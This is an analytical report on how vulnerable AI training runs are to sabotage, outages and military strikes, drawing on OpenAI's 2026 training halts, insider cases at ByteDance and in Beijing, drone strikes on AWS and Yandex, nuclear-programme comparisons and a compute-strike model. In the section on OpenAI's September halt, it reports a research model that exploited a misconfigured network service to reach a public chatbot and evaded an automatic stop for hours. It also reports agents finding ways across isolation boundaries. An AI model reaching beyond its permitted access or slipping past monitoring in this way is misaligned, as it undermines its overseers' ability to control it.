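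Google has trained models across data centres since at least 2023, when it did so for the largest of the first Gemini models. It did the same for Gemini 2.5. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre, so that they could work on the same training jobs. But smaller runs hardly need a second site. Microsoft pre-trained its own MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GPUs in one cluster at one site, and repeating work after failures took only 6.5 hours in total.

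The usual reason for splitting a training run is limited electricity. In March 2024, the software engineer Kyle Corbitt passed on a complaint from a Microsoft engineer working on a cluster for GPT-6. The engineer reportedly said the team had to connect GPUs in different regions because putting more than 100,000 H100s in one state would bring down the power grid. This account is second-hand, and the limit no longer held two years later, when OpenAI trained Astra at one site in Texas on more than 100,000 newer GPUs, which draw more power each.

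OpenAI went from training GPT-4.5 on several clusters to training Astra at one site. Multi-site training looks more like a workaround for limited power than a permanent change in how developers build models.

### Larger sites and shared landlords

The largest sites keep growing. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the biggest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. A year earlier, Kryś and colleagues had described well over 100 megawatts as hard to obtain in one place. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, about four times as many as Astra's run used.

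Astra's run nevertheless used only a modest part of OpenAI's hardware. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are 6 per cent of that, or about 15 per cent if each counts as two and a half older ones. If a fire had destroyed the Texas site during the run, OpenAI would have kept most of its computing capacity, but it would have had to find 100,000 well-connected GPUs elsewhere and take them from users and researchers.

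Some developers also rent data centre capacity from the same company. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A power failure or an attack at one SpaceX site could interrupt two or three rival developers at once, even though their projects look independent. Counting developers can therefore overstate how widely the industry has spread its risk.

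### OpenAI's halts of 2026

OpenAI halted much of its frontier training twice in 2026. These halts are the best available evidence of how a developer with many training runs copes when some of them stop.

The first was the summer pause after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI began by stopping frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, but many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. The two-week pause itself applied to RL training on the latest models intended for release. Other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported.

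Having many separate jobs helped OpenAI, because engineers could decide which to restart first. They gave priority to safety and alignment research. A few days after the large RL run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. Perhaps the large run had met the new requirements sooner. It may also have been the run the company least wanted to delay.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after that restart. The launch did not depend on the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, but the company had also delayed parts of Astra's own development.

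The second halt began on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an internal research model that had to work out from clues who had written a blog post. Its search tool gave no useful results, so it exploited a misconfigured network service to question a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to cancel the run by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

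A developer can discard a model more easily if it has others. If OpenAI's whole programme had depended on this one, the company would have had a strong reason to repair it and carry on despite its doubts. But OpenAI may not have lost much, since this was a research model and not an announced product.

OpenAI paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of its own agents tested the defences and found misconfigured services and unknown flaws in open-source software. Some of these weaknesses let agents move between systems or communicate with others that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from.

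Since October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains. The models now practise browsing on stored web pages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow releases.

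One of the models OpenAI held back was GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had upgraded Sol, the cheaper model in the family, to version 6.1 a few weeks after Astra first launched, and in November it released version 6.2 of both models, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. In a test of real coding work, the new Sol came within half a point of the new Astra at about a fifth of the cost. For coding at least, a second product line can largely replace a flagship model that is held back.

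These releases are weaker evidence that OpenAI can keep making progress during a halt, because a company can ship a model whose training was nearly complete when the halt began. The effects of a longer halt might have appeared only months later, when the next models were due.

The halts were still expensive. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its $50 billion compute commitment, spread evenly over the year, comes to about $137 million a day. If the September pause had left a tenth of that capacity idle for 11 days, the cost would have been about $150 million, ten times the upper estimate for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The loss would have been smaller if OpenAI used the chips for other work. Its new monitoring is an ongoing expense and uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it covers.

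A voluntary halt is much milder than an attack. OpenAI knew why it had stopped, kept its weights, chips and staff, chose which work to exempt, and could restart once it was satisfied with the repairs. An attacker could strike at the worst moment, destroy equipment or leave engineers unsure which checkpoints to trust. So the two pauses show that OpenAI can survive a few weeks without its most important runs, but they reveal little about how it would recover from losing them.

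They are better evidence about common-cause failure. A single weakness in shared research systems stopped many runs at once, and more runs on the same systems would not have helped. The work that continued was either less risky or already protected by stronger controls.

### Is sabotage one of the reasons?

Developers have not given fear of sabotage as a reason for these changes. Google and Microsoft link sites to get more chips and power for a single run. Epoch says that experiments take a large share because developers need to find out which ideas work, and that developers turned to RL because of better returns and pressure from competitors. Engineers did consider reliability when designing the larger runs, but they were mainly thinking of faulty hardware.

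OpenAI comes closest to mentioning sabotage in its August post, where it writes that the new controls help protect its research environment "against attacks". But the attackers it discusses are mostly its own models, and it does not mention a rival who wants to ruin a training run.

Many of the controls would hinder such a rival too. OpenAI has cut research clusters off from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of standing access rights. However, the monitoring system makes it easier to interrupt work. When it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is sensible when the danger comes from the model, but an intruder who could set off convincing alarms might stop a run without damaging anything.

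## What have real attacks and insider sabotage done?

Insiders have disrupted AI training at two Chinese companies, damaging research projects. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres. The strikes mostly interrupted cloud services, which rent computing power and storage to other businesses. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state ruining a rival's frontier training run, but such sabotage could stay secret, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

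### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models, as Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024). The company later sued the intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, accusing him of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). According to ByteDance, he disrupted one research project in its commercialisation technology team and did not affect official projects or other business.

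Rumours on social media described a much bigger incident, with more than 8,000 GPUs affected and losses above $10 million. The headline of Rogelberg's article repeated the $10 million. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated, according to am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs cost about $384,000 a day, so a loss of $10 million would mean Tian had wasted 26 days of work on all of them. A training run that large does not fit the project ByteDance describes.

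ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage in public, but much less reason to do so in court. It asked for 8 million yuan in damages (about $1.1 million), roughly a ninth of the rumoured loss, plus a public apology and a small sum for expenses. The court found that Tian had breached his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and forfeit all his wages, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *挑战李飞飞*, citing his October 2026 interview with Bloomberg. The award is about 6 per cent of the damages ByteDance sought, though the court may have had reasons for the lower figure other than the size of the damage.

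Accounts of what Tian did still differ. IT之家 writes that he admitted shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. In am730's version of the same interview, he deliberately disrupted and contaminated other people's training. A stopped program can resume from its last checkpoint, usually with little loss. If he altered the training itself, his colleagues might have had to discard up to two months of results. ByteDance's public statements do not give a recovery time, which would help show which account is right.

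Having many separate projects seems to have limited the damage, since ByteDance's official projects continued. But it may also have given Tian his motive. Researchers who run many experiments on shared chips compete for those chips, and each can gain by stopping someone else's job. Spreading development over more experiments does not remove this problem unless the developer also prevents staff from interfering with one another's work.

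### An engineer who deleted another department's data

A second insider did more visible damage in Beijing in September 2024. China's top prosecutors published the case in August 2026. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked in a technology company's department for short AI-generated dramas. That summer, the company told the department to move its data to a new cluster and said its staff would then lose access to the old one. On 3 September, Wang logged in to the old cluster with his previous password, started deleting the AI games department's files, and went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later and stopped the deletion.

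By then, 89 terabytes were gone, more than Meta's upper limit for the size of a full Llama 3 checkpoint. The lost data included training material collected over several years and the development files of models that generate 3D objects from text. The department could no longer train its models and stopped development to focus on recovering the data. The published accounts give no figure for how long this took. The company went to the police seven weeks after the deletion.

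Wang claimed he thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an outside acquaintance use the company's computing resources, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for that person's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan ($30,000). He lost his appeal.

The two departments had separate projects but shared a cluster, and an account from one could delete all of the other's data. The company had announced that it would withdraw access to the old cluster, but Wang's password still worked. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, it removed about 5 terabytes an hour, so an alarm within the first hour would have saved roughly 94 per cent of the data. If the company had kept a complete copy that Wang's account could not reach, it could have restored the files.

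### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

At the start of March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

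Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers can keep copies in several zones so that their services survive if one zone fails. Amazon's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, after which the whole region became unavailable. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

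In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to data held only in one of the three Emirati zones. In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Markovic (2026) describes this as a permanent loss of customer data. Martin writes that the data had been at two facilities, but in Bahrain the loss included everything customers had kept only in that region.

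Amazon's own recovery has been slow. At the end of April, it expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months. It had suspended billing there, and its status page listed 37 services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By mid-September, it still had no date for restoring service and did not plan to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

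Most customers recovered much sooner because they could move to other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach. In Bahrain, Amazon advised customers to leave after the first zone was damaged, and most had done so before the second one failed in April. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same night, only customers with copies outside Bahrain could have recovered their data. With several weeks' warning, a developer could easily copy a training run's checkpoints to another region, but it would still have to find another cluster.

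The availability zones helped against fires and power cuts, but they were all within range of the same attacker, so the war was a common-cause failure for anyone who relied only on several zones in Bahrain. Copies in another region offered much better protection.

Amazon's announcements concern customers' services and data and do not mention a lost training run. The strikes have had a clearer effect on plans for future AI data centres. The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates are considering spreading out a major project's facilities and building some underground. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war may be only part of the reason, because OpenAI had announced its involvement ten months before the first strikes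 and still had not signed when they began.

### The Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

From 23 September 2026, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, including DataGroup and MiroHost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* reports the Russian defence ministry's claim that Ukrainian data centres process intelligence for the armed forces.

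Some facilities had to suspend operations, and one attack temporarily cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026). Some websites also went offline temporarily. There are no comparable figures for how much data the companies lost or how long repairs took. The reported damage was to internet access and hosting, with no sign of an effect on model training.

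Mint reports that Ukrainian providers have used servers in the European Union for backups, so some of their data was beyond the reach of the strikes. Russian companies have less freedom to do this because strict rules require them to keep data in the country. Backups abroad protect only data, but Ukraine is also moving digital infrastructure underground, which protects buildings and machines.

### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

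The Ukrainian attacks on Yandex come closest to a physical attack on AI training. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, develops YandexGPT, one of the country's leading language models. In four days, drones hit three of its five large data centres, including both that housed its AI supercomputers.

| Site | Date in October 2026 | Supercomputers | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Fire, whole site shut down |
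| Kaluga | 9 | None | Several modules disabled |
| Vladimir | 11 | Galushkin | Whole site shut down |

The attackers may not have been aiming at AI. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that either could have been the target. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described Russian strikes on his country's data centres and said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. This suggests that Ukraine wanted to hit data centres, although it does not show that Ukraine wanted to stop a training run.

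**Lost services and data.** The strikes disrupted payments, taxi bookings, food delivery and music streaming, as well as online shops and other businesses that used Yandex's cloud. Taxi drivers took orders by phone and got addresses by text message. Yandex restored its key services by the end of October, about three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months.

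How much data Yandex could recover depended on where it had kept copies. Its file-storage service, Yandex Disk, kept copies of each file at different sites. Reassembling the damaged storage racks and restoring fragments of files took several weeks, but by 30 November users could reach 99.99 per cent of their data again. Yandex had not confirmed any case of losing every copy of a file.

Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' affected data and lost the remaining 2.84 per cent because of damaged equipment and missing backups, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still turn them off.

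The two supercomputers at Sasovo contained 2,688 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 2021, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). That is less than 3 per cent of the number in the GPT-6 Astra run, and A100s are much older chips. Still, the machines were important to Yandex, which had used them to train YandexGPT and could not easily replace them under Western sanctions.

Nobody outside Yandex knows for certain what happened to the three supercomputers. T-Invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, concluded that all three were out of action indefinitely. According to its investigation, summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a cooling system that draws in outside air let soot into the server racks, causing short circuits. T-Invariant estimates that cleaning could take up to six months and replacing the chips several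 years, and concludes that the strikes have halted development of YandexGPT.

Yandex declined to say in October whether the supercomputers were damaged. *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026) reports that at the end of that month, Yandex announced that all its services were working again with their main functions. T-Invariant's claim could still be true, because a company can keep offering an existing model without being able to train the next one. Running a model can take far fewer chips than training one, and is easier to divide between sites. Vedomosti's summary of Yandex's December account of the recovery covers files, the cloud, payments and taxis, but not the supercomputers.

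A serious setback to training is therefore plausible, but a delay of several years is far from proven. T-Invariant's longest estimate assumes that Yandex has to replace the chips, but Yandex might be able to clean some of them or train elsewhere. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could use Chinese infrastructure. Martin expects the strikes to slow Russian AI further but to barely affect the global race, because Russia is well behind the leaders. It is unclear whether Yandex was training a model when the drones struck, or where it kept its checkpoints. If it had copies elsewhere, it may have lost computing capacity but little training progress.

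Having several data centres helped Yandex withstand the first strike, but by the third, disruption was widespread. After the first, Yandex said that its core consumer services were unaffected, though many users complained of problems. This fits the assessment of a source familiar with Yandex's systems. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports that the source told the Russian outlet The Bell that losing one data centre need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems and losing three could endanger core services.

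A system like this protects reasonably well against accidents, which would rarely disable three separate sites in the same week. But drones that can reach one site can often reach others, and Ukraine chose to attack these sites within days of each other.

Yandex's supercomputers had less protection than its services. The company could keep several copies of a photograph at modest cost, but it had only three supercomputers, two of them in the same place. Spreading them out more would have helped against these strikes only if one had been at a site that escaped. Mint points out that small facilities close to users can take over some computing tasks but cannot replace the large clusters needed to train advanced AI.

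The attacks continued after the Yandex strikes. On 14 October, a drone hit a Sberbank data centre in Balakovo, which Martin says was still under construction. On 18 October, another hit a data centre of the internet company VK, which said its services remained available as normal.

Yandex now plans a more distributed infrastructure. On 2 November, President Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data centre operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for services on a government list, so that those services can keep running during attacks or internet shutdowns. The reserve may keep essential websites online, but it is not intended for AI training. TechRadar reports that some Russian companies have started looking for data centre space in Kazakhstan.

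### Attacks that may never become public

Known cases are likely to overrepresent physical strikes relative to hidden sabotage. A burning data centre is hard to hide, especially when thousands of customers lose service, but tampering with a training run may be known to only a few employees, or only to the attacker.

The two insider cases show how slowly such incidents can become public. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it only in October, when rumours were circulating. The Beijing deletion took almost two years to become widely known, and the company is still unnamed in published accounts. The state of Yandex's supercomputers remained uncertain even after the highly visible strikes on the company. A frontier developer would also have reasons to keep quiet about a sabotaged run, since an announcement could alarm investors and reveal to the attacker what had worked. The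 government might also ask the developer to say nothing while investigators looked for the culprit.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against highly disruptive attacks than against minor or hidden ones. Destroying a flagship cluster would probably cause a fire, a power failure or a sudden search for replacement chips, which many people would notice. Losing months of a run would also be hard to conceal from staff and business partners who expected a new model. A state is therefore unlikely to have destroyed a recent flagship run at a leading American developer without any public sign. A delay of a few days, or a hidden change to a model's weights, could much more easily have gone unreported.

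## How long would an attack set a project back?

In a quantitative model published in 2026, even very large attacks on a state's AI chips would delay its progress by an estimated one to five years. This estimate is untested, and it is too soon to tell whether the recent strikes on data centres have caused any lasting delay.

Nuclear programmes have a longer record of attacks than AI projects. Some depended on a single plant while others had several routes to the same goal, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a project's structure affects the delay.

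### One source of heavy water

During the Second World War, German physicists tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Pure graphite also works, but the Germans had ruled graphite out, at least partly because their samples were impure. Their research therefore depended on a hydroelectric plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, the only large source of heavy water in Europe.

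In February 1943, Norwegian commandos working with the British destroyed the heavy-water equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway and about 500 kilograms of heavy water. German engineers had the plant producing again within months. American bombers attacked it in November, and the Germans then decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

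Historians disagree about how much the attacks delayed Germany's nuclear work. In their last experiment, in early 1945, German physicists came fairly close to a self-sustaining reaction but had too little uranium and heavy water. Without the attacks, they might have had a working reactor before the war ended. But a bomb would have required much more work than a reactor, and the German army had already decided in 1942 against an industrial bomb programme. The attacks may therefore have hardly delayed a bomb, even if they delayed the reactor considerably.

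Estimates for AI have the same problem. An attack might delay one model by months without changing when its developer reaches a later goal, so a figure for the delay means little without the milestone it refers to.

### Several routes to a bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, depended much less on any one plant. It enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium, the other material suitable for a bomb. They used graphite, but the project also built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed.

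The project's leaders chose this variety because they did not know which method would work, a reason similar to Nelson's argument for parallel prototypes. The variety helped in 1944, when physicists found that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned. Los Alamos switched to a more difficult design for plutonium and kept the simple one for uranium.

By 1945, the three uranium enrichment plants worked largely in sequence, with one plant's output feeding the next, and the electromagnetic plant did the final step. Losing that plant in the spring of 1945 would have delayed the uranium bomb even if the other two were intact. The plutonium bomb would have been unaffected, so the project then had two separate routes to a weapon, although it had four ways of producing bomb material.

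Nobody attacked these plants, so their resilience can only be inferred from how the project was built. Historians also cannot say how much sooner or later the bomb would have been ready if the same money had gone into fewer methods. Like specialist distillation, the sequence of uranium plants had parallel parts but depended on one final step.

### Iraq before and after Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of such raids argue that they prevent a state from getting nuclear weapons, or at least delay it. Whether this raid did either is still disputed.

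Iraq's Osirak reactor would have been a poor source of bomb material. It was not well equipped to produce plutonium and was under international safeguards. France, which supplied the reactor, had pledged to shut it down if it detected weapons work, according to an article from USC Dornsife. Iraq would probably also have lost its fuel supply if it had produced bomb material illegally.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

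Her interviews with several Iraqi nuclear scientists suggest that the earlier effort had been "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to acquire know-how it would need if it later obtained a second reactor, one without safeguards and better suited to producing plutonium.

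Imad Khadduri, who worked on the programme before 1981, gives a more innocent account in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. He says that he was certain the work was not for military purposes, and that the bombing made the scientists angry enough to work on weapons. His account is valuable evidence of his colleagues' mood, but he may not have known what Iraq's leaders intended.

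Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). Some of the money was wasted and some went into a more expensive method, so the twenty-five-fold increase in spending overstates how much the programme sped up.

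After the raid, Iraq also moved from a reactor that inspectors could visit to enriching uranium in secret. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* notes that United Nations inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how extensive the programme was and how close it had come to producing a bomb.

The length of the delay depends on what Iraq would have done without the raid. If its leaders would soon have built the second reactor, the raid may have delayed them by several years. If the effort would have continued without clear direction, as Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. In either case, the Gulf War interrupted the programme Iraq built after the raid.

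### Stuxnet at Natanz

The computer worm Stuxnet, which became public in 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, estimates that it damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected, which matches a common estimate of about 1,000 out of 9,000.

Unlike Osirak, Natanz contained thousands of similar machines, and Iran could replace the broken ones while the others kept working. The formula for losing part of a multi-site run gives a rough estimate of the delay. With 12 months of work left and 11 per cent of capacity permanently lost, it is 12 × 0.11 ÷ 0.89, or about six weeks. Replacing machines would shorten the delay.

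Officials in the Obama administration estimated a much longer delay, of 18 months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that Iranian enrichment had soon recovered. The two sides may disagree partly about what to count. A count of broken centrifuges omits the time a plant loses when staff do not know why machines are failing and stop healthy ones to investigate. Silent corruption causes the same loss of trust in a training run.

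### A model of strikes on AI compute

The 2026 strike model is the most detailed attempt to estimate such delays for AI. It covers physical attacks on the United States or China and projects when each country would reach certain levels of AI capability with and without an attack. The most advanced level is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains.

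Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the argument that mutual sabotage probably won't work, mentored the strike model's author, and Abecassis gave feedback on the model. Their agreement with the model's conclusions is therefore not fully independent support.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given performance, effective compute doubles although the chips are the same. The calculation has four steps:

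1. It sets the amount of effective compute needed for a milestone, such as an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, or ASI.
2. It projects how much compute each country will have. Global growth comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and Epoch AI's data on clusters and frontier developers show how the chips are distributed. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute, which falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack because the author expects tighter restrictions on its access to chips.
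3. It estimates how much more efficient algorithms become as compute grows, using a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
4. It removes the compute that an attack destroys, recalculates the date of the milestone and reports the difference as the delay.

The author varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attack also hit chip production, whether it was a single attack or a continuing campaign, and whether the defender gave its surviving chips to one developer.

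### Why new chips repair most of the damage

In the "minimal" scenarios, an attacker destroys either the largest data centres or chip production, but not both. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing compute has very little effect on the timeline, because the country adds so many new and better chips each year that the destroyed ones would soon have been a small part of its total.

As a simplified example, suppose a country's compute triples each year. It has a stock of S on the day of the attack, and would have had 3S after one year and 9S after two. The attack destroys 90 per cent of the stock, leaving 0.1S, but new chips still arrive on schedule. After a year, the country has 0.1S + 2S = 2.1S. Without the attack, it would have reached 2.1S after about eight months, so it is about four months behind. After two years, it has 8.1S and is little more than a month behind.

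Attacks on chip production have the opposite pattern. Very few factories make advanced chips, and packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, is similarly concentrated. The strike model estimates that destroying these plants would probably prevent more than 90 per cent of new compute for years. The peak delay is nearly ten times as long as for attacks on data centres alone.

In the simplified example, an attack that destroys no existing chips but prevents 90 per cent of new ones leaves the country with 1.2S after a year and 1.8S after two. The country falls further behind over time. The table compares this with the other scenarios, assuming that each attack destroys or prevents exactly 90 per cent.

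| What the attacker destroys | Behind schedule after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing compute only (minimal) | 4 months | 1 month |
| Chip production only (minimal) | 10 months | 18 months |
| Both (medium) | 25 months | 25 months |
| Both, plus 90 per cent of the new chips that still arrive (maximal) | 35 months | 43 months |

These figures cover only the stock of chips. They leave out the research that the lost chips would have supported and the better algorithms that continue to appear while chips are scarce, so they are not the same as the strike model's delays, but they follow the same pattern.

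Attacks on chip production work well only if they come early, because a project that has already installed the chips it needs can finish without new ones. By the time there is strong evidence of a dangerous system, most of the project's compute is likely to be in place, so an attacker would have to hit the data centres directly.

The "medium" scenario combines the two kinds of attack. In the strike model, this adds little to the peak delay, but the attack remains effective until later in the project. A country that has lost most of its existing chips depends more on new ones, so the missing factories matter for longer.

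Only a continuing campaign has a much larger effect. In the "maximal" scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of existing compute and then 90 per cent of new compute every month. If the factories are also gone, only about 1 per cent of the planned additions survive. This would be a long war against another country's industry, very different from the quick sabotage of a single training run.

In every scenario, an attack in the last year before a country would have reached ASI delays it by at most three years. The estimate of up to five years can apply only to earlier attacks. To cause a delay of several years, an attacker would need to hit several dozen sites, and might need to disable more than one part of a single data centre or factory.

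### Giving one developer the remaining chips

A government could respond by taking over most of the surviving compute. In the strike model, the government gives 90 per cent of what is left, and of everything built later, to the leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a leading developer normally has only part of its country's chips and uses some of those to serve customers. In the strike model, the starting figure for the share that serves customers is 37 per cent. Suppose the developer has a fifth of the country's compute. Its research then gets 0.2 × 0.63, or 12.6 per cent of the national total. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's chips and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what remains for research, that research gets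 9 per cent of the original total. It has lost less than 30 per cent of its compute.

After a weaker attack, the developer could end up with more compute than before. For example, China might blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to slow the United States down. If the American government reacted by giving its existing chips to one company, that company could have several times its previous research capacity.

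The calculation leaves out some harms of the transfer. Businesses, hospitals and government agencies would lose AI services they might by then depend on. Rival developers would also lose their chips, and the country would lose the chance that one of them succeeds where the leader fails. A country with diversified development before the attack would have nearly monolithic development after it, with one organisation responsible for most of its progress.

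Recovery could also be slower than in the strike model, at least for pre-training. The attacker would presumably have destroyed the largest sites first, and surviving chips in different places are not equivalent to one large cluster. No one has yet shown that methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can combine smaller sites for a flagship run.

### What the estimates leave out

The strike model treats a country's computing power as one quantity, so it cannot show what happens when an attack destroys one important run. Losing the GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra would barely reduce the national total, but losing every checkpoint near the end of such a run could set OpenAI back by months. Delays of years come mainly from a shortage of chips, which storing checkpoints elsewhere does not relieve.

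**Funding.** The strike model assumes that a country keeps building data centres on its original schedule after an attack. Its author accepts that private investors and insurers might be reluctant, and suggests the government could pay instead. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warns that trillions of dollars of investment face growing geopolitical and security risks.

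This assumption has a large effect on the result. In the simplified example, the country adds 8S of new compute in the two years after the attack and ends up about a month behind schedule. If fear of further attacks cut the additions to 3S, the country would be almost a year behind. Lost investment could therefore delay the project more than the physical damage. A government that sees AI as essential to its survival might well replace the lost investment, but it would have to do so quickly and on a very large scale.

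Opposition at home could have a similar effect. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a hostile state could use information campaigns to amplify local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that serve them. If this delayed construction, it would reduce the supply of new compute, which matters more in the strike model than the chips already installed.

**Research by AI.** The three-year limit also depends on an accelerating loop in which AI systems improve algorithms, which then make the AI systems better. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives an idea of how strong this loop might be, with a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as possible.

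A millionfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over a year is six factors of ten, or one every two months if growth were even. Losing 90 per cent of the chips would cut computing power by a factor of ten, so better algorithms would make up for it in about two months. In practice it would take longer, because the destroyed chips would have run the AI researchers and their experiments. The millionfold figure is also a guess about a situation that nobody has observed.

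With a weaker loop, algorithms would make up for lost chips more slowly, and an attack could cause a delay of more than three years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would become ten times as efficient in about two years. The people most likely to consider such an attack expect very fast progress, and on their assumptions the delay would be comparatively short.

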